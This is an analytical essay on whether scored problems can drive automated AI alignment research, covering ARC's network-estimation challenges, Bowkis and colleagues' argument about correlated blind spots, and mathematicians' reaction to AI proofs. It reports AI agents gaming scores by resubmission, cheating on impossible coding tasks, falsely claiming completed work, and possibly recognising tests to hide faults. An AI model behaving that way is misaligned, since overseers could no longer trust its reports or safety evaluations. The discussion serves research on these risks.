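The obvious alternative is sampling, or running the network on many random inputs and counting the mistakes. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 1,000 samples give an estimate with a typical error of about 0.67 percentage points, and reducing that to 0.067 takes 100,000 samples. ARC's test is whether a calculation from the weights can be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computing.

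The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks for this purpose, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The best-studied ones have to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest of these has 10 parameters and takes a list of two numbers, x<sub>0</sub> and x<sub>1</sub>, so it only needs to find the position of the smaller one. ARC's researchers showed that it does this by comparing a multiple of x<sub>0</sub> with a multiple of x<sub>1</sub>. For some inputs the two multipliers differ by about one part in 2<sup>11</sup>, so the network goes wrong only when the numbers are almost equal. Geometry then gives an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2<sup>11</sup>, or about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as accurately.

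A network with 32 parameters was harder, but the researchers roughly matched sampling and think they more or less understand it. They got stuck on a network with 432 parameters. They worked out what five of its 16 hidden neurons do (one roughly tracks the largest number seen up to two steps earlier) and built a better network by hand from the same idea, but they could not turn this into a good estimate of the original network's accuracy. A strength of the test is that ARC had to count the attempt as incomplete, whereas an ordinary interpretability paper might have presented those five neurons as a success.

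ARC has posed the 432-parameter network as an open challenge. The method has to work on average over many slightly altered copies of the network, so a lucky guess would not be enough. This is about as close as alignment research has come to a problem on the Erdős list, because the network is public, the target is exact, and a program can check an answer. Solving it would still fall far short of understanding a language model with billions of parameters, although ARC argues that anyone who hopes to do that should first find networks of this size easy.

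### A contest and its awkward winners

ARC has made more progress with untrained networks that have random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes a method that calculates the average output of such a network without running it. For wide networks, the method is more accurate than sampling. Hilton compares this to the base case of a proof by induction. The next step would be to update the estimate as training changes the weights, which he expects to be much harder.

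*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a competition that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd opened to improve the method. Contestants submit a program that receives a random network's weights and estimates the network's average outputs within a fixed computing budget. They can use AI systems as much as they like. ARC wanted to see how far AI systems could get by raising a well-defined score, and it expected the best programs to avoid sampling.

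AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in the first phase tended to be variations on sampling. In response, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep, which helps methods like ARC's. The change was reasonable because they want to learn about calculation from weights, but it shows that accuracy per unit of computing was only a proxy for that goal.

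They also learned less from the score than they might have hoped. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey, cites a contestant who found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions scored better than his or her own, and that nearly all of those had no public explanation. Nobody at the top of the table had published a method. ARC had anticipated some of this and set aside a separate prize, worth $20,000 in the second phase, for the entry that most improves understanding. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* warns that opaque code optimised by AI is of less interest and leaves the award to ARC's discretion, so a contest designed around a precise score also relies on subjective judgement.

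ARC also tried to remove the fuzzy judgement by looking for a formal property to replace "mechanistic", its informally defined term for a calculation from the weights. Sampling has an average squared error proportional to 1/n after n samples. The sum of these errors over every n is infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic method could always do slightly better, so that its sum would be finite. Researchers could then have asked AI systems to search for any method with a finite sum.

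The conjecture was false. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they verified in Lean. The proposed replacement had another weakness, since some non-mechanistic methods that sample at carefully spaced points also do better than random sampling. The researchers still find the property a helpful target to give AI systems, but they no longer treat this line of work as a priority.

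In this case, mathematical success carried over to a question from an alignment agenda. ARC's staff and visitors had spent about a person-year on the conjecture. Hilton and colleagues call that a strategic mistake, mainly because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. They have since moved effort towards conceptual work, writing and infrastructure.

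### When a measurable target was not enough

Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a new training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The target was the improvement from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper describing this method. They could measure their progress and spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but their best result was 15% of the human method's gain.

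On the same scale, the agents in the weak-to-strong study achieved about 420% of the human gain (0.97 / 0.23). Part of the contrast comes from the human standard each study used. Wen and colleagues compared their agents with older methods that two people had tuned for a week. Epoch AI chose a published success that most human researchers would probably also fail to match in a few days. Epoch AI also tested only one such method.

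The kind of problem may also matter. Agents do well when they can combine known techniques and quickly see which combination scores best. The company Prime Intellect had agents compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better than the other models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method. If an alignment problem needs a new idea, today's agents may be unable to solve it even when their attempts can be scored.

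### Three ways a score can fail

A high score can mislead because the solver gamed the test, because the result holds only in the test setting, or because the case the designers planted differs from cases that arise naturally. These faults need different remedies, and a test free of one can still have the others.

Designers can make gaming harder by keeping the answers on a separate machine and judging the final entry on fresh data. AIcrowd ranks contestants by running each team's chosen program on unseen networks. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions stopped their agents' tricks only when the cap was around ten in hundreds of hours, and that under any practical limit the agents rationed their attempts.

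Somebody also has to inspect the method. In the study of ten failures, one AI monitor read each program before it ran, and another searched the agents' transcripts afterwards. They flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. If chance variation in a score has a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of ten identical runs will be about 0.03 too high on average. Scoring on fresh data removes this advantage, but it doesn't catch cheating that the monitors fail to recognise. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. When few attempts truly succeed, a small number of undetected cheating attempts can make up much of what a developer accepts.

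A result obtained without cheating can still fail to generalize, so researchers usually test it on different data and larger models. Chen and colleagues found that agents needed several benchmarks from the start, because raising the score on only one did not produce a general improvement. The new data must also lack the patterns that shortcuts exploit. Wen and colleagues had set aside harder mathematics and coding questions to catch shortcuts, but the shortcuts worked on those too because the harder questions had the same hidden patterns.

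Some settings take too long to test often. In the study of ten failures, each method trained for about half an hour on one processor. A failure that appears only after an agent has worked for days would allow far fewer attempts, and Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities. They also did not check whether their improvements last through the long reinforcement learning on other tasks that production models undergo.

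The difference between planted and natural cases is the hardest to measure. A small teacher model makes mistakes that a larger student may easily recognise as noise. People's mistakes are often systematic, and a model that has read a lot of human writing may have learned to reproduce them. A method could therefore recover nearly all of the gap when the teacher is a weak model, but much less when the teacher is a person. Hidden objectives raise a similar doubt, because the auditors in Marks et al. could search training data that their colleagues had prepared to create the objective, while an objective that arose by accident might leave no such evidence.

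Designers can plant behaviours in several different ways and see whether a method finds all of them. Anthropic reports that its introspection adapters work on models that researchers fine-tuned very differently from the ones used to develop the technique. A method that passes this kind of test is less likely to be detecting only the traces of one planting procedure, but the test still covers only behaviours that somebody thought to plant.

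Natural failures could also supply an answer key. Chen and colleagues suggest training a system to predict the failures of each new generation of models from what developers knew about the previous one. Nobody would have to plant failures, because later experience would show which predictions were right. However, this would work only for failures that somebody eventually noticed, and a model that successfully concealed its aims would be recorded as having no failures.

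## From solved items to an aligned system

When OpenAI withdrew three of its October proofs, the other problems in the release stayed solved. Mathematicians have to state the earlier theorems a proof relies on, so they can trace which results a mistake affects.

In alignment, solved problems are only evidence for judging whether a particular AI system is aligned, and its developer uses that judgment to decide whether to release the system.

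### How sound research could support a wrong verdict

Bowkis and colleagues consider a developer that relies on AI agents for its alignment research. One generation of agents, working with people, gathers evidence about the next. The developer uses this evidence in an overall safety assessment, here an estimate of the probability that the new agents are not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help assess their successors.

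The agents might sabotage this research, or nobody might find a way to align the next generation. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside. They are concerned with agents that do not scheme but still produce research that is convincing and wrong. Their argument has five steps:

1. Researchers have to rely on proxies, and somebody has to judge what the results imply about the system.
2. An assessment combines many results that share assumptions and methods, and somebody has to judge how far they overlap.
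3. Human judgement is systematically flawed on both questions. Reviewers miss some mistakes, and agents that learn from human judgement repeat them.
4. In most fields later work exposes such mistakes, but in alignment a misaligned system may already be in use by then.
5. A developer could therefore deploy a dangerous system while confident that it is safe.

The fourth step matters most, because scientists have often judged badly and recovered. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, on little evidence, that light travelled through a medium called the aether. They gave up the idea because of Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of correction works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. In alignment, researchers could discover their mistake through a catastrophe.

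They also expect AI agents to make mistakes that are harder to find than human ones. An agent might reveal to a model that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py", a mistake a human researcher would be unlikely to make. Agents also produce more research than people can review carefully. If agents later design the measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect every study that uses it.

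Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often any of this happens. They cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and another in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing its task 29% of the time. But people caught those errors, so the figures are little evidence of how common uncaught errors are. They also accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to spot, because the models' intentions often appear in their written reasoning. Developers can therefore still learn from mistakes with today's systems. The argument is strongest for future systems that can hide their aims better and do more damage.

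### Ten studies with one blind spot

Suppose a model has a serious fault, and ten studies each have a 10% chance of missing it. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose that all ten studies assume the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, and that there is a 5% chance that the model recognises tests and hides the fault in all of them. Each study can still have a 10% chance of missing the fault overall. If q is the chance that a study misses it when the assumption holds, then 0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10, so q is about 0.053. The chance that all ten miss the fault is

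0.05 + 0.95 × q<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.05.

This is 5%, or 500 million times the figure for independent studies. A reviewer who read the studies one at a time would see no difference between the two cases, because each study has a 10% error rate in both.

| Number of studies | Chance that all miss the fault, if independent | Chance that all miss it, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
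| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | one in ten billion | 5.0% |

Because of the blind spot, the third study barely reduces the chance of missing the fault, and even a thousand studies that relied on the same assumption would not reduce it much further. One study that did not depend on the assumption, and had its own 10% chance of missing the fault, would reduce the overall chance from 5% to 0.5%.

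The difference could easily change a decision about release. Suppose the developer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the model has the fault, and the studies never raise false alarms. After ten clean results, the chance of a fault is about one in 40 billion if the studies are independent, but one in 81 if they share the blind spot.

The developer will rarely know which case applies. If the developer thinks there is even a 1% chance that the studies share this blind spot, the chance that all ten miss the fault is about one in 2,000, five million times the figure for independent studies. The result depends almost entirely on a fuzzy judgement about how the studies overlap.

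Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of overlap. Agents may share weights and training data, human reviewers may share biases, and a whole field may share concepts and methods. Mathematicians who use AI already encounter the first. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes asking two or three other models to find what is wrong with a promising argument. Their objections often save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as conclusive, because their errors are not independent.

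Comparing studies two at a time can also fail to reveal overlap. Suppose studies A and B each miss half of all faults, independently of each other, and study C misses a fault exactly when A and B give the same result. Every pair of studies then looks independent, but all three miss the same quarter of faults, instead of the eighth they would all miss if they were fully independent. Overlap can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed models could not do this would become unreliable at the same time.

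Ten proofs of ten different theorems are much less fragile. If each proof had a 10% chance of being wrong, a mathematician would expect nine to be correct. A shared mistake might invalidate several at once, but nobody would have multiplied the ten error probabilities to get a one-in-ten-billion chance that all the proofs were wrong, and then acted on that figure.

### What solved problems can still contribute

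Solved problems are still useful, because a good result can narrow the question that remains. The example suggests that a reliable way to tell whether a model recognises tests would narrow it more than any number of further clean tests.

Bowkis and colleagues agree that an assessment is easier to make when it depends on fewer pieces of evidence, and easiest when one experiment is decisive. But a developer who asks an agent to pick out the few studies that matter has to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent periodically produce a small set of new studies that captures what a large body of research has found. A second agent would see only the small set and try to predict the conclusions of the larger body, and the accuracy of its predictions would be the set's score. People could then read everything the assessment relied on. But if studies in the larger body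 shared a mistake, a small set that reproduced it would score well.

Another reply, from Carlsmith, is that checkable work can come first and improve the tools for judging the rest. One way to do this is to train agents on a task people can check and hope the skill carries over to one they can't. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and researchers could then ask it to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The two tasks look similar, and an agent that predicts the results well may have learned a lot about what makes models lie.

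Bowkis and colleagues doubt that researchers could confirm this. If the existing tests miss some kind of lie, an agent can predict the tests' results perfectly without learning anything about that lie. Measuring whether the skill carried over would also require a way to judge the harder task, which the training was meant to provide. A theory that reliably predicted how training generalises would solve this problem, but that is the vague item on Bowkis and colleagues' own list of research ideas. So this way of using checkable work depends on progress on a question that nobody has yet stated exactly.

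The third reply is scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising work that is too difficult for people to judge directly. Most of them divide a hard judgement into easier ones. In debate, for example, a human judge may only need to examine the step on which the two AI systems disagree. This suits deductive arguments, because one false step defeats an argument and an honest debater can point to it.

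Some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy. For example, a judge might have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a new agent, and experts could disagree. Bowkis and colleagues think dividing the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they regard it as an open question how often this is true in alignment.

Their other doubt is about combining the answers. In the ten-study example, a judge could correctly confirm that each study has a 10% chance of missing the fault. Multiplying those probabilities would still give a one in ten billion chance that all ten miss it, when the true figure was 5%. A debater could point out the shared assumption, but the judge would then have to estimate how likely it was to be false, which may be as hard as the original question. Some safety engineers draw networks that show how pieces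 of evidence depend on each other. Bowkis and colleagues think such techniques may help, although a network can include only the dependencies that somebody has noticed.

Researchers could study some of this difficulty with scored experiments. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing whether agents can forecast groups of related events, which requires estimating how far the events depend on each other. They also propose having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with help from agents, tries to find them. Either experiment could fail as any scored experiment can, but both would measure how well people and agents combine evidence, and the debate about automated alignment currently has few such measurements.

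### Could solving problems hasten deployment?

The computer engineer Wei Dai argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that solving some safety problems could make an unsafe system more likely. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow deployment while it remains unsolved, and illegible if it is so obscure or hard to understand that they may well allow it anyway.

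Suppose a legible problem will take four years to solve and an illegible one six. Leaders wait only for the legible problem to be solved, so they deploy after four years, two years before anyone has solved the illegible one. If AI agents solve the legible problem in two years instead, leaders deploy four years before the illegible one is solved. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may have little or even negative value for preventing an existential catastrophe. He thinks making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

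In *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), he lists as one illegible problem that AI systems need to be competent at philosophy before people can rely on them for safety research. Forethought's interview with him, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, discusses whether AI systems' wisdom will inevitably lag behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science.

A problem can be legible without being well-posed. Leaders understand the danger of a model that helps terrorists, though nobody has stated exactly what would count as preventing it. The question of how long FairBot's proofs must be is nearly exact, but it probably means nothing to most leaders. Dai's argument is most relevant to problems that are both legible and easy to score, such as the deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests that Chen and colleagues' agents reduced.

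Several readers doubted that leaders would delay deployment even to solve legible problems. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders deploy regardless, solving a legible problem doesn't bring deployment forward and may make the system safer. Dai answered that his argument then applies only to problems that would delay deployment. This keeps the argument valid, but it may apply to few problems.

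Another reader was suspicious of any argument that people should avoid a straightforward improvement because others will respond badly to it. The reply was that people who build more capable AI could defend their work in the same way, by leaving safety to somebody else. The same reader also worried that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, and gave the example of training models on human approval, which can leave exactly the mistakes that people miss.

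Dai himself gives the best reason to work on legible problems anyway, which he attributes to Paul Christiano and which is that researchers may have to learn to align current models before they can tackle the less legible problem of aligning much stronger ones. Another reply was that many of Dai's philosophical problems could wait until people had built a powerful AI system, provided that the system let them correct it.

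Nobody in the discussion had data on how leaders respond when researchers solve a safety problem. I think Dai's argument is a good reason to ask what a solution would lead a developer to do, but a weak reason to leave a known fault unfixed. A developer that counts solved problems and releases its model at a certain number would make the mistake he describes.

### What the solved lists gave mathematicians

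Even in mathematics, where each theorem has its own value, many leading researchers were unhappy with what they received from AI. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the field's highest prize, published a declaration that the goals of AI companies and of mathematicians are "severely misaligned". By 16 September more than 7,200 people had signed it. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that the declaration came in the same week that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The signatories included Terence Tao, who had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier.

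*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Tao (2026) posted, calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. People almost always had to find new ideas before they could solve a famous problem. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution, sometimes until it could go into a textbook. A solved problem was therefore a good sign that understanding had grown. The medallists fear that AI companies can now produce solutions so quickly that this later work does not happen.

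In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) writes that people usually publish lists of open problems to suggest promising lines of work, and that they expect whoever solves a problem to help others understand the solution. Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal for solving a problem that Cohn had worked on for years, and he counts this as a gain for himself because her solution opened up work that he could contribute to. He writes that AI solutions may contain new and important ideas but are often cryptic and needlessly complicated, and he considers an impenetrable solution "barely progress at all".

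Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, makes similar complaints about OpenAI's October papers but also finds "tremendous ideas" in them. He adds that even solving every problem in the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures connecting different parts of mathematics, would not have "solved" number theory, just as the periodic table did not solve chemistry.

Other mathematicians rejected parts of the declaration. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but disagrees that understanding is every mathematician's main goal. He thinks the field has benefited from having both mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand and those who try to understand in order to solve problems.

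Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a stronger objection from Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind. He points out that mathematicians already use theorems whose proofs they have not fully absorbed, so verified AI proofs add to their tools. The other response, by M. Levent Doğan, accepts that understanding matters most but blames universities and journals for rewarding the number of papers long before AI companies arrived. The Oxford mathematician András Juhász, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), argues against preserving unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working. Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, expects AI to bring enormous benefits to economics, his own field, and thinks economists cannot yet foresee most of them.

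It is too early to tell who is right, since absorbing a major result can take years. Litt (*A beginning for mathematics*, 2026) thinks human understanding could stall even while AI systems become superhuman at mathematics, but could also deepen if universities and other institutions adapt.

Nguyen's objection is a good one for mathematics, where anyone can build on a Lean-checked theorem without understanding its proof. It is much weaker for an overall safety assessment, because to judge what a result implies about a new model, a developer has to know why the result held for the old one and what could make it fail. Gowers's point doesn't carry over well either, because few people want solutions to alignment problems for their own sake.

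The mathematicians' experience also suggests that declaring a problem solved can discourage follow-up work. Bessis announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on a conference slide and never wrote out the proof. He hoped a younger mathematician would, but he now thinks that by claiming the result he removed the incentive. Cohn likewise observes that mathematicians get less credit for clarifying a discovery than for making it. If an alignment list marked a problem as solved as soon as a proof or a high score arrived, researchers might have little reason to do the slower work of finding out what the result implies for real systems.
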